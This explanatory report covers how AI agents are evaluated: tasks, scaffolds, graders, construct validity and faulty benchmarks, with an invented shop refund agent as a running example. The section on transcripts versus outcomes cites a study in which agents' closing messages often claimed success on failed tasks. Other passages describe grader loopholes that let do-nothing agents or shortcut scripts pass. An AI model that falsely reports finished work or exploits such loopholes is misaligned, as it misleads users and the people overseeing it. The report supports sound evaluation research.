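# How AI agents are evaluated: what the tests measure and how they are designed

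## What an evaluation of an AI agent consists of

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over several steps to complete a task, together with the software that runs it. Companies use agents to answer customers, repair software, search the web and operate desktop programs. To evaluate an agent, someone gives it a defined task, records what it does and grades the result against criteria set beforehand. Developers run these tests to decide whether a new version is fit to release. Outside evaluators run them to compare models or to check whether a model could help with something dangerous, such as a cyberattack.

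For earlier language models, a test was usually a question, an answer and a rule for marking the answer. Agents are harder to test because they take actions, such as issuing a refund, deleting a file or booking a flight, and what an agent does at one step changes what it faces at the next. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide that the AI developer Anthropic published in January 2026, names the parts of an agent test in terms plain enough to use here.

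### What counts as an evaluation

An evaluation needs a defined task, a recorded attempt and a grading rule fixed beforehand, because someone who writes the rule after seeing the results can nearly always interpret them so that the agent they favour passes. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the best-practice document of an international network of government AI institutes, recommends that evaluators state the purpose of the evaluation and the quality they mean to measure before they build or run anything.

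Setting the scoring rule early can mean that a good solution fails. Anthropic's engineers describe a flight-booking task in which the model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The attempt failed under the rule as written, although the solution was better for the customer than the one the designers had in mind.

Prepared tests are one of several sources of evidence about an agent. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency, describes them as "a common measurement instrument" and says they cannot meet every objective. Live monitoring records an agent's work with real customers, but nobody sets the tasks in advance, and the right answers are usually unknown. An A/B test splits live traffic between two versions of the agent and compares what users do. Its designers choose the measure in advance, but the tasks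 still come from users.

User votes are a borderline case. On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two models' answers, each voter supplies both the question and the standard for judging the answers, so the votes are not an evaluation by the definition above. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) uses a broader definition that includes this kind of pairwise comparison as a way of grading, but leaves out the study of a system's effects on people after its release.

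Users also evaluate agents by trying them out, which they call "vibe-testing". *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 51 volunteers, nearly all of them technical people. Of these, 82% had vibe-tested, and 86% had met a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. But vibe-testers pick their own prompts and criteria, so two people who disagree about a model may never have tested the same thing.

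### An invented case: the broken order

In this invented example, an online shop has a support agent that can read customer accounts, check a customer's identity, issue refunds and send messages. An annoyed customer writes, "My order came broken, sort it out." The account shows two recent orders, a $48 lamp and a $35 set of glasses. The shop's policy allows refunds of up to $100 after an identity check.

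The request is underspecified, which means that it leaves out something the agent needs in order to act correctly. The evaluators, however, have settled the missing facts. The lamp is the broken item, the customer wants the money back, and the customer will say so if the agent asks. Success then requires the following:

- The agent understands that the customer wants a damaged delivery put right, though the message never mentions a refund.
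- It notices that the message fits either order, and asks which one arrived broken instead of guessing.
- It checks the customer's identity before any money moves.
- At the end, the shop's database holds one refund of $48 for the lamp and none for the glasses.
- Whatever the agent tells the customer about the refund agrees with the database.
- The reply suits an annoyed person: it acknowledges the trouble and gets on with fixing it.
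- The agent manages all this every time, including when another customer words the same complaint differently.

An agent that refunds both orders pays out $83, which is within the $100 limit, but it still fails. This case is based on an example in Anthropic's guide, in which an agent handles a refund for a frustrated customer. The graders in that example check that the agent showed empathy, gave a clear explanation, verified the customer's identity and kept the refund to $100 or less. They also confirm that the refund went through and limit the conversation to ten turns.

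### The parts of an evaluation

In Anthropic's terms, the broken-order case is a *task*, a single test with fixed inputs and stated criteria for success. Each attempt at it is a *trial*. Evaluators run several trials of each task because the same agent can ask about the lamp in one trial and guess in another.

The agent under test is a model plus a *scaffold*, the software that passes the model its inputs, runs its tool calls and returns the results. The model's instruction to refund $48 is only text until the scaffold executes it. Separate software, the *evaluation harness*, runs the test. It sets up a clean copy of the shop's database, starts the agent, delivers the customer's message, records what happens and applies the graders. A *grader* is the code, other model or person that scores some aspect of the trial. A *suite* is a collection of related tasks. The shop's suite might cover refunds,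 cancellations and complaints that the agent should hand to a human.

Terms vary between sources. Anthropic also calls the scaffold an "agent harness", which researchers often shorten to "harness", so a paper about harnesses is usually about scaffolds. NAAIMES calls a set of tasks an "evaluation", and notes that other people call this a "benchmark" and reserve "evaluation" for testing as a whole.

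People easily confuse a trial's *transcript* with its *outcome*. The transcript is the full record of the trial: messages, tool calls and results. The outcome is the state of the test environment when the trial ends. If the agent writes "I've refunded your lamp", the transcript includes that sentence, but the outcome includes a refund only if the database records one.

Agents often report success on tasks they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 recorded runs on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline, retail and telecom customers. In retail, 895 of 4,029 runs failed, and in 47% of those failures the agent's closing message claimed that the job was done. An evaluation that relied on closing messages would have passed these failed runs, which make up about a tenth of all retail runs. Across all three industries, the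 share of failures with a false claim of success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. Advani identified the claims by searching closing messages for phrases such as "successfully" and "all set". This method is crude, but human readers agreed with its labels in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

### One score for model and scaffold

Suppose the scaffold shortens long conversations to save space and removes the customer's reply about the lamp. The agent then refunds the glasses, and the report attributes the failure to the model. Anthropic's guide states that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the scaffold working together.

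The scaffold can greatly affect an agent's score. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran four models under each of four scaffolds on the same tasks, with four trials per task. On LOCA-Bench, a set of long planning tasks, the model MiniMax M3 averaged 12.67 out of 100 under the scaffold Pi CLI and 87.00 under Codex CLI. On 45 software-repair tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench, however, the same model had its lowest average under Codex CLI, 30.56, compared with 62.78 under OpenCode. The ranking of models also changed with the scaffold. On the repair tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview scored higher than MiniMax M3 under Codex CLI (36.11 to 30.56) but lower under OpenCode (32.22 to 62.78).

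Public rankings can hide the scaffold's effect on scores. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite results from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repair tasks. Six leading models scored within 4.9 percentage points of one another under a shared scaffold, but Claude Opus 4.5's score rose by 9.5 points, from 45.9% to 55.4%, when it ran under a different one. They argue that on long tasks, among models of similar ability, the choice of scaffold often matters more than the choice of model.

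Other comparisons found that the scaffold had a much smaller effect. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reports that changing the scaffold shifted the same model's pass rate by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest difference was clearly distinguishable from chance. However, the number of tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) used per solved task differed by up to 40 times. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a study of agents on AI research tasks, three models ranked in the same order under all three scaffold settings, and the scaffold mainly affected how much each model's results varied from run to run.

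The thesis is too strong as a general rule, but the practical advice still holds. The scaffold's effect on a score ranges from negligible to decisive, and readers can't tell how large it is from a model's name and a percentage. Reports should state the scaffold and its version beside each score, and comparisons between models should either use one scaffold for all of them or deliberately test several.

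### From one answer to many steps

A mistake in a task with many steps can affect every step that follows, whereas a mistake in a single question and answer affects only that answer. Suppose the support agent wrongly assumes early on that the glasses are the broken item. It may then check the customer's identity properly, refund exactly $35 and write a courteous confirmation. Each of these steps looks fine in isolation, but the customer hasn't been refunded for the lamp, which is the item that broke.

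*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) sets out a simple model of how errors compound. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a task of t steps succeeds with probability p^t. At 99% per step, an agent completes ten steps without error 90% of the time and a hundred steps only 37% of the time. The longest task it can complete half the time has ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, so raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% doubles that length, from about 69 steps to about 138.

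Real errors are not independent, however. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in software, computer use and science in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software work and 5.3% in computer use. After a wrong step, the rates were 40.4% and 58.1%. Some of that jump probably comes from pooling different tasks and agents, since hard tasks and weak agents produce many wrong steps whether or not one causes the next. Still, the jump is hard to reconcile with a constant error rate.

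Clustering changes how errors are distributed across runs. If the two software rates held throughout, about 4.8% of steps would be wrong in the long run. If errors at that rate were scattered at random, about 25% of runs of 28 steps, the average length of the software runs in the study, would have no errors. With clustering, about 43% would have none, and the remaining runs would have more errors each on average. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats independent compounding as "a useful null model" but similarly finds that real runs tend either to go well or to fail badly, for reasons that researchers cannot yet predict.

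In the study by Rahman and colleagues, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs where they had made a mistake. Recovery was far more common in software work, where a failing test exposes the error. In 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs, the final step looked correct on its own, so an evaluator who reads only the end of the transcript will miss most of these failures. This is why the harness keeps the whole record and graders look at the outcome.

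### Looking for new abilities and guarding old ones

Evaluators build test suites for two purposes. A capability evaluation measures what an agent can do. Anthropic advises starting with tasks the agent struggles with, so that the pass rate is low and has room to improve. A regression evaluation checks whether the agent still handles everything it used to handle, so its pass rate should be close to 100%. A score of 60% on a regression suite means that something has broken, while the same score on a capability suite may be good.

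Tasks can move from one kind of suite to the other. When the shop first builds its support agent, the agent might guess which order the customer meant in most trials of the broken-order task, and the task measures whether it can handle the missing information. Once the agent asks nearly every time, the task is of little use for measuring new ability. It then "graduates", in Anthropic's term, to a regression suite, and the shop runs it again whenever someone changes the model, the scaffold or the wording of the refund policy. Descript, a company whose agent edits video, runs two suites for this reason, one to measure quality and one to catch regressions.

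## Defining the quality to be measured

A suite that measures an agent's quality needs a definition of quality. The online shop from the broken-order example wants its agent to give good customer service, but a grader can't look that up in a transcript or a database. Someone has to decide what counts as a sign of good service, how to record those signs and how to turn them into a number.

### From a loose idea to a number

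Social scientists have long had the same difficulty with ideas such as democracy and media bias. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) adapt a four-level framework from political science to AI.

The *background concept* is everything people mean by a term. For good customer service, that might include quick answers, correct refunds, kindness and, for the shop's accountant, avoiding unnecessary payouts. The *systematized concept* is the explicit definition that evaluators choose from this range. It specifies observable signs, called indicators, and how they combine into a measurement. One indicator might be whether the agent asked which order was broken before it issued a refund. *Measurement instruments* are the tools used to record the indicators, such as a database query that looks up refunds, or a rubric (a written list of criteria) for an LLM judge, a language model used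 as a grader. The *measurements* are the resulting numbers, such as 70 passes in 100 trials.

According to Wallach and colleagues, AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. The shop would do this if it told an LLM judge to rate the customer service in each conversation from 1 to 10. The scores would depend on whatever definition the judge model had picked up in training, which nobody at the shop could read. Human graders have the same problem. The crowdworkers for StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two benchmarks for stereotyping by language models, received only a general definition of a stereotype and had to decide for themselves whether a factually true generalisation about a group counts as one.

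A written definition also helps people find out what they disagree about. If the support manager would give a conversation 9 and the judge gives it 5, the manager and the person who wrote the rubric may have different ideas of good service, or they may agree and the rubric may express their idea poorly. The written definition lets the shop tell which. Support staff, who know the customers best, can also debate the definition without reading any grader code.

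### Five qualities instead of one

For a support agent, good customer service divides fairly naturally into five qualities, though other divisions are possible. These five leave out speed and cost, which the shop can measure directly.

| Quality | What it means for the shop's agent | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | The agent works out what the customer wants done | Whether the agent then does it correctly |
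| Accuracy | Its actions and statements fit the facts and the shop's policy | How it words them |
| Tone | Its wording suits this customer in this situation | Whether the content is true |
| Handling of ambiguity | It notices when a request leaves out something it needs, and finds out before acting | Misreading a request that was clear |
| Consistency | It does equally well when the shop repeats or rewords a request | How good its usual level is |

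The right-hand column is there because one mistake can look like several. When the agent refunds the glasses without asking, the refund is wrong, but the original mistake was overlooking the second order. Evaluators may count this mistake under both ambiguity and accuracy, but they should say so, since the agent then loses marks twice. Unlike the other four qualities, consistency takes more than one trial to observe.

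A single overall score doesn't show which quality an agent lacks. Suppose two agents each pass 70 of 100 trials. One fails 30 times because it guesses which order the customer means. The other always asks which order, but refunds the wrong amount 30 times. They need different fixes, and a shop whose customers rarely have two recent orders should prefer the agent that guesses.

Averaging marks can hide even more. Suppose a conversation earns 9 out of 10 for understanding, 9 for handling of ambiguity, 10 for tone and 0 for accuracy, because the refund never went through. Its average is 7, the same as for a conversation that earns 7 on everything. The rule for combining indicators is therefore part of the definition. Wallach and colleagues' main example is text that demeans social groups, where adding up the demeaning phrases makes sense. But in customer service, courtesy can't make up for a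 missing refund, so the shop might make accuracy a condition of passing and report tone separately.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and found that in 61.2% of them, the target was defined as a combination of several abilities. They recommend measuring each ability separately, but accept that a combined score can be useful when no single measure is adequate.

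### Construct validity

Each of the five qualities is a *construct*, meaning that evaluators can't observe it directly and have to infer it from what the agent does. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score is evidence about the construct it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers wanted to measure things like personality but had no true value to check a score against. Construct validity is broader than task validity (a task can be solved if, and only if, the agent has the ability being tested) and outcome validity (the grader reports success if, and only if, the task was done). A suite in which every task and grader is valid could still measure something other than good service.

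Evaluators support a claim of construct validity with several kinds of evidence. One is *content validity*, which means that the test includes the important parts of the construct and nothing else. If every customer in a test suite for tone is annoyed, a high score is weak evidence about how the agent writes to someone who is confused or grieving. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a school mathematics competition that students take without calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark built only from them would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

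*Predictive validity* is the extent to which scores forecast something outside the test. If the shop's accuracy score has predictive validity, higher-scoring versions of the agent should have fewer customers who write in again about the same refund.

*Convergent validity* means that a score agrees with other measures of the same construct. The shop could check this by asking experienced support staff to rate the tone of 200 conversations, then comparing their ratings with the LLM judge's. Strictly, the comparison should be with an already validated measure, but people who evaluate AI agents rarely have one.

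*Discriminant validity* means that a score does not correlate too strongly with a different construct. For example, if a judge gives an agent higher marks for tone whenever a refund goes through, the judge is partly grading accuracy.

Wallach and colleagues list three further kinds of validity: whether the test looks reasonable (face validity), whether its scores agree with what people already know about the construct (hypothesis validity), and how the measurement affects people (consequential validity). They also stress that evidence gathered in one setting may not hold in another. A tone rubric that works for a furniture shop needs to be checked again before a bank uses it.

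### How benchmark makers define what they measure

Bean and colleagues searched the proceedings of six leading AI conferences, and 29 expert reviewers examined 445 papers that introduced a benchmark. Of these papers, 78.2% defined the quality they set out to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, meaning that the quality, such as harmlessness, has many possible definitions or no clear one. So only about two in five benchmarks had a stated, widely accepted definition. Of all the papers, 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

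The reviewers agreed only moderately with one another. On a random sample of 46 papers that the team reviewed twice, agreement averaged 0.524, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Other reviewers might therefore have found noticeably more or fewer contested definitions. The figure for statistical tests is probably more reliable, since a missing test is easier to spot than a contested definition.

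The reviewed papers date from 2018 to 2024 and mostly concern models answering questions, not agents carrying out tasks. The search also missed benchmarks that companies release without peer review. The review is good evidence about academic habits up to 2024, but it can't show whether the people who build agent evaluations now do any better.

### Whether tests of the same quality agree

Desai, Truong and colleagues checked convergent and discriminant validity on a large scale in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (September 2026). They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, of which 17 tested capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 tested safety matters such as bias and the refusal of harmful requests. The researchers labelled each benchmark with the quality its makers said it measured. They then dropped four benchmarks on which the best models barely beat the middling ones, and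 four with formatting problems. They ranked the models on each of the remaining 48 and calculated how closely each pair of rankings agreed. If the labels describe what the benchmarks measure, rankings from benchmarks that share a label should agree more closely than rankings from benchmarks that don't.

Capability benchmarks with the same label ranked the models similarly, but those with different labels often did too. Reasoning benchmarks correlated with knowledge benchmarks about as strongly as with each other. Summarisation was the only exception. Safety benchmarks often ranked the models differently even when they shared a label. For bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content, many of the correlations between benchmarks with the same label were close to zero or negative.

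The researchers repeated the check on individual test questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they predicted the models' answers once using a single ability score per model and once using a separate score for each benchmark. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, separate scores improved the predictions by only 0.011 for reasoning paired with knowledge, but by 0.062 for refusal paired with over-refusal, the tendency to turn down harmless requests. So the method can distinguish between qualities when models really differ on them.

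Agreement between benchmark rankings often depended more on how the benchmarks are scored than on what they are supposed to measure. When Desai and colleagues considered both, a shared score format had about twice the effect of a shared label for the quality measured (0.275 against 0.138). When they instead grouped benchmarks only by whether an LLM judge graded them, the effect of the label disappeared. If the shop uses one LLM judge to mark understanding, tone and handling of ambiguity, the marks may rise and fall together because of how that judge scores.

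The study also found individual benchmarks that seem to be mislabeled. In one question from BBQ, a test of social bias, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias when they release a model.

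Reasoning and knowledge may be different abilities even if their scores are correlated, because both may improve together, as height and vocabulary do in children. Desai and colleagues did not adjust for some models being better at everything. A weak correlation does not always mean a test is bad, either. The Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies, combines five signs that need not go together. Good customer service also combines separate qualities, since an agent can be courteous and wrong. A weak correlation between tone and accuracy would therefore be no cause for concern, but a weak correlation between two tests of tone would be. The study covered only tasks with a single exchange, so it is not yet known whether agent benchmarks show the same patterns.

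Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis that appeared online in February 2026, tries to separate particular abilities from a model's overall size. The starting point is a standard model from psychology:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one AI model's benchmark scores, f is a shorter list of its underlying abilities, L contains the weights that connect abilities to benchmarks, and e is error. If two benchmarks both measure mathematical reasoning, that ability should have a positive weight on each of them (convergent validity) and a smaller weight on a history quiz (discriminant validity).

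Earlier researchers who fitted models of this kind to AI systems tended to find that a single general factor dominated. In one study of 591 AI models, this factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores. Kearns argues that such factors are largely proxies for model size, although in that study size explained only 25% of the variation in the general factor. In Kearns's alternative, the "structured capabilities model", size affects abilities, which in turn produce scores, with some error. On results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, it fitted the data better than the standard model once the comparison allowed for complexity. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than a method that extends scaling laws, formulas that predict performance from size.

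This is progress towards measuring construct validity numerically, but it requires scores from a large population of models of known size, which a shop choosing between two agents doesn't have. Someone also has to work out which ability each factor represents, by looking at the benchmarks that depend on it and judging whether a name like "mathematical reasoning" is a fair description.

### When a narrow score is enough

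Some people doubt that evaluators need all this theory. Wallach and colleagues report hearing that current evaluations may be flawed "but they kind of work". A better argument is that an evaluation may only need to predict how a system will perform. What Kearns calls the Common Task Framework has been a convention since the US defence research agency DARPA adopted it in the late 1980s. Under this framework, researchers train a system on one part of a dataset and score it on the rest. The score supports the modest claim that the system will do about as well on more data of the same kind, which requires no theory of the underlying ability.

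The shop could test the agent on 500 past refund requests drawn at random. If the agent issues the right refund in 92% of them, the shop can expect roughly 92% next month, provided that next month's requests are similar. Bean and colleagues take a compatible view of GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They consider it generally valid for measuring performance on such problems, though some models have probably scored higher because they saw the questions in training. They ask for more clarity when people treat its scores as evidence of logical reasoning.

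The argument is sound as long as the claim is narrow. It works well for refunds, which leave a record in the database, but badly for tone, because evaluators have to define a failure of tone before they can count any. Even counting refunds involves a decision about quality, since a correct refund with a rude message counts as a success. How much an evaluation needs to define depends on what people will conclude from it. Claiming that "the agent issues the right refund in 92% of cases like these" requires very little definition, while claiming that "the agent gives good customer service" requires defining all five qualities and having some evidence that the tests measure them.

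### What to state before testing

AI 800-2, draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, begins with defining the objectives of an evaluation and selecting benchmarks to match. It covers both language models and agents. NIST published the draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. It still appears to be a draft, since NIST's list of updates from the responsible centre included no final version in early December.

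NAAIMES, which built its own guidance on the draft, asks evaluators to do more than state a purpose and name a quality. They should define the quality in precise, operational terms, state what the definition includes and excludes, and measure any components separately or at least keep them from distorting the result. They should also consider whether the test is meant to measure an abstract concept or predict a real outcome. NAAIMES leaves agent evaluations outside the guidance's formal scope but says its practices apply to many of them. It also warns that automated grading can lead evaluators to favour whatever machines score easily. At the shop, that would mean favouring refund amounts and identity checks over tone.

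In a short statement for its tone suite, the shop could write that the purpose is to decide whether a new version of the agent may answer customers without a human reading its messages first. It could define tone as wording that suits the customer's mood and situation. The suite would cover written complaints in English, but not other languages, phone calls or whether the agent's claims are true. The score should predict how experienced support staff would rate the same conversations.

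## Tasks, test environments and simulated users

Once the shop has defined good service, it needs tasks, which are situations where an agent can provide that service or fail to. A badly made task can make the score misleading even if the definition was careful. For example, a good agent may fail because the test database lacks the order the customer is asking about, or a useless agent may pass because doing nothing leaves the database in the right state.

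### Where tasks come from

Anthropic's engineers advise teams to begin with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures. The shop could find these in its support queue and bug tracker, starting with the failures that hurt customers most. If the agent has no customers yet, developers can base tasks on the checks they already do by hand before each release. A small suite is enough early in development, when changes to the agent tend to have large effects. With thirty tasks, developers can detect a rise in the pass rate from 40% to 80%, but not from 90% to 92%.

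Tasks drawn from past failures are harder than ordinary work, so the pass rate on a suite of them doesn't estimate how often the agent succeeds with customers. The suite also leaves out mistakes nobody complained about, such as a refund that was too large.

Evaluators widen coverage by sampling tasks from the whole range of use. In *SkillForgeBench*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) started with more than 50,000 "skills", written procedures that tell an agent how to do a particular kind of work. They removed duplicates and unusable entries, had a language model rate the rest for complexity, required knowledge and resources, and took the best evenly from each field. The result was 842 tasks in five fields, including business and technology. The team also searched 20 public forums to see how people phrase such requests, so that the task instructions would read less like a template.

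Including equal numbers of each kind of request in a test suite ensures that rare kinds appear, but it distorts the overall score. Suppose that 80% of the shop's requests are about refunds, 15% about cancellations and 5% about suspected fraud, and that the agent handles 95%, 80% and 40% of them correctly. The agent would score about 72% on a suite with equal numbers of each, but 90% if each result were weighted by its share of requests. The shop needs the weighted score to predict how many requests the agent will handle correctly, and the 40% figure to decide whether the agent should handle fraud.

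Steunebrink (2026), in *How to Create a Benchmark*, argues that experts should write or at least specify the tasks, which should have real business value and be difficult for the best current agents. Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 tasks that scientists drew from their own research, fits this description. The strongest agent its makers tested, Claude Opus 5 running in the scaffold Claude Code, completed 30% of them. At the shop, the experts are the support staff, who know which requests go wrong because they answer the complaints, though they may not be able to program a test harness.

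### Criteria that two experts would agree on

Anthropic's guide suggests checking that two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict on whether an attempt passed, and that they could pass the task themselves. In the broken-order task, any two experienced support workers would fail an agent that refunded the glasses. They might disagree about an agent that first demanded a photo of the broken lamp, if the shop's policy doesn't mention photos. The shop should settle that point before testing, because otherwise the verdict depends on who grades the trial. The customer's message can be deliberately vague as long as the criteria for success are clear.

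Everything the grader checks must follow from something the agent was told or could find out. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found that several of its tasks broke this rule. Agents were told to reach a stated score but had to exceed it to pass. According to Anthropic, models that followed the instructions, including Claude, did worse than models that ignored the stated goal.

Tasks taken from real work can still be unfair. The software-repair tasks in SWE-bench Pro come from changes that programmers had made to real software. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 as suspicious, and five software engineers then reviewed each of those. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1% of the whole set. A parallel review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision,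 found 200 (27.4%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its earlier recommendation to use the benchmark. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher.

Some tests required code details that the instructions never mentioned. Some tasks left out a requirement that the agent couldn't reasonably guess, or described the wrong behaviour. Other tests checked so little that an incomplete repair would pass. OpenAI attributes much of this to the source of the tasks. Programmers on a shared project often settle the details in long discussions, and they write tests to check one particular change without considering other ways to make it.

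When the instructions and the grader disagree, evaluators can change either one. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks that agents carry out through a computer's command line. The AI developer Z.ai had already repaired some of these tasks, mostly by adding the grader's unstated requirements to the instructions. Buchanan's team more often changed the grader to accept any correct solution. They argued that telling the agent what the grader checks for gives away part of the solution, whereas changing the grader leaves the task as hard as its author intended. Changing the grader works only if the unstated requirement was arbitrary. If the shop's grader requires an identity check that the policy omits, the policy needs correcting.

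### Proving that a task can be solved

A reference solution is a worked attempt that passes every grader. In the broken-order task, the agent would ask which item broke, check the customer's identity, refund $48 and report the refund truthfully. Running this solution through the harness proves that the task is solvable and that the graders accept at least one right answer. Anthropic's engineers consider a reference solution useful for every task. If a leading model fails all 100 trials of a task, they first suspect a fault in the task.

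The reference solution should use the same tools as the agent. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), which reports repairs to a benchmark of office work, describes a task in which the agent had to find the person with the fewest or most assignments. The search tool returned at most five results, and no other tool could list everyone, so no agent could reliably succeed. A solution copied from the answer key would still have passed, but attempting the task with the agent's tools would have exposed the fault.

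Ten email tasks in the same benchmark rejected every accurate copy of the requested text because the prompt and the answer key represented line breaks differently. In several other tasks, the request always read "more than", but the answer key sometimes contained the answer for "less than".

A reference solution shows only that one way of solving a task passes its tests. Terminal-Bench 2.0 had a reference solution for each task. Before release, its makers also reviewed the tasks by hand and with language models, and searched them for loopholes. Buchanan and colleagues still found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks, including 16 whose instructions didn't match their tests. After the repairs, the average pass rate on five tasks rose from 15% or less to more than 50%, and on one of them from 5% to 80%. Agents had often solved these tasks before the repairs, but the tests had rejected their solutions.

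### Cases where the agent should hold back

A suite should include cases where the behaviour under test would be a mistake. Anthropic learned this when it built tests for web search in its Claude chatbot. If every test question had needed a search, the team might have ended up with a model that searched for almost everything. The team therefore wrote some tasks that needed a search, such as finding the weather, and others that the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. Getting the balance right took many rounds of changes to both the prompts and the tests.

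The shop has the same problem with clarifying questions. If every test customer has two recent orders, an agent that asks "Which order do you mean?" at the start of every conversation gets full marks. The suite also needs customers the agent should help without asking, both those with one recent order and those who name the lamp in their first message. It should also include customers who want a refund that the policy forbids, because an agent that never refuses would cost the shop money.

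Requests that the agent should refuse are hard to grade by checking the final database. The correct result is an unchanged database, so an agent that crashes before reading the request also passes. On one well-known benchmark, an agent that did nothing outscored a real agent for this reason.

### Task validity and the Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) report that result in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. They studied 17 widely used agent benchmarks and earlier reports of faults, and used what they learned to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Its three parts cover task validity, outcome validity and how developers report results.

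A task can lack validity in two ways. Something other than the agent's ability may get in the way, such as a search tool that hides half the staff, or an agent without the ability may pass anyway. The checklist has ten items on task validity:

| Part of the task | What the developers should do |
|---|---|
| Tools | State the software versions that the agent needs; make sure that outside services stay available and allow enough requests; detect interruptions and stop the test when one occurs |
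| Environment | Clear away everything left over from earlier tasks; keep the agent away from the answers; freeze the setup when the benchmark comes out |
| Implementation | Verify the answer key; verify the setup; supply a program that solves the task automatically; look into odd results from pilot runs |

Checking for odd results takes little effort but is easy to overlook. If agents keep failing a task that looks easy, it may be impossible, and if weak agents pass only the hard tasks, those tasks probably contain a shortcut.

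Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity (mostly grader errors), and all ten fell short in how they reported results. The team chose benchmarks for their popularity and for the variety of abilities they tested, so these proportions may not hold for agent benchmarks in general. However, large AI companies were using these benchmarks to advertise their models. The team also used the checklist to revise CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, during its development, which reduced overestimation of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

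In τ-bench (tau-bench), agents serve simulated customers under a company's written policy. In some of the airline tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. The benchmark counted an empty response as a success on these tasks. As a result, an agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks overall, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%.

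Evaluators can guard against this by running a do-nothing agent on every suite and publishing its score as a baseline. They can also require evidence of work, for instance that the agent looked up the ticket and told the customer why it couldn't change it. More elaborate fake attempts catch subtler faults. *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, 2026), a guide from the AI platform Hugging Face, rebuilds a task in which agents analyse graphene measurements by fitting curves to them. A script that skipped the fitting and only read off the heights of the peaks got the expected final ratio on all eight tasks, according to *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (PyTorchKR, 2026), a Korean summary of the guide. The guide's solution was to check the fitted values as well.

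### Errors in half of the airline tasks

Many of the same airline tasks had the opposite fault of failing agents that had done the right thing. A Princeton University leaderboard, on its page *Benchmark* for the original τ-bench airline set, lists known problems in 24 of the 50 tasks. Some answer keys held the wrong passenger details. Others required the agent to cancel a flight that the airline's policy didn't allow it to cancel. Some task descriptions were ambiguous, and some tasks required actions on dates that had already passed. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, found that wrong answer keys and underspecified tasks limited how high τ-bench scores could go, and released a corrected version called τ-Bench Verified.

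The Princeton team also scores agents on the 26 sound tasks alone, on a second *Benchmark* page. The best score is 83.1% on these tasks and 58.8% on all 50. The average across the 13 agents listed is about 62% on the sound tasks and 44% on all 50. If both pages use the same runs, the top agent on the sound tasks passed at most a third of the faulty ones.

The faulty tasks also hid differences between agents. The best and worst agents were 37.5 points apart across all 50 tasks, but 51 points apart on the sound ones. When nearly every agent fails a task because its answer key is wrong, the task does little to separate strong agents from weak ones. Anyone who used the original airline scores to judge whether agents were ready to serve customers would have underestimated the good ones, and might have thought the choice of agent mattered less than it did.

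AI models now help to find such faults, but they miss some. Buchanan and colleagues had models read each task's files, past transcripts and user complaints, and propose repairs for people to approve. They tried the method on 34 tasks from another collection, Harbor-Index, whose makers also checked every task by hand. The models flagged 14 tasks, 12 of which were faulty. The models missed a wrong reference answer and a question with two plausible answers, both of which take some knowledge of the subject to notice.

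### Keeping the test environment clean and stable

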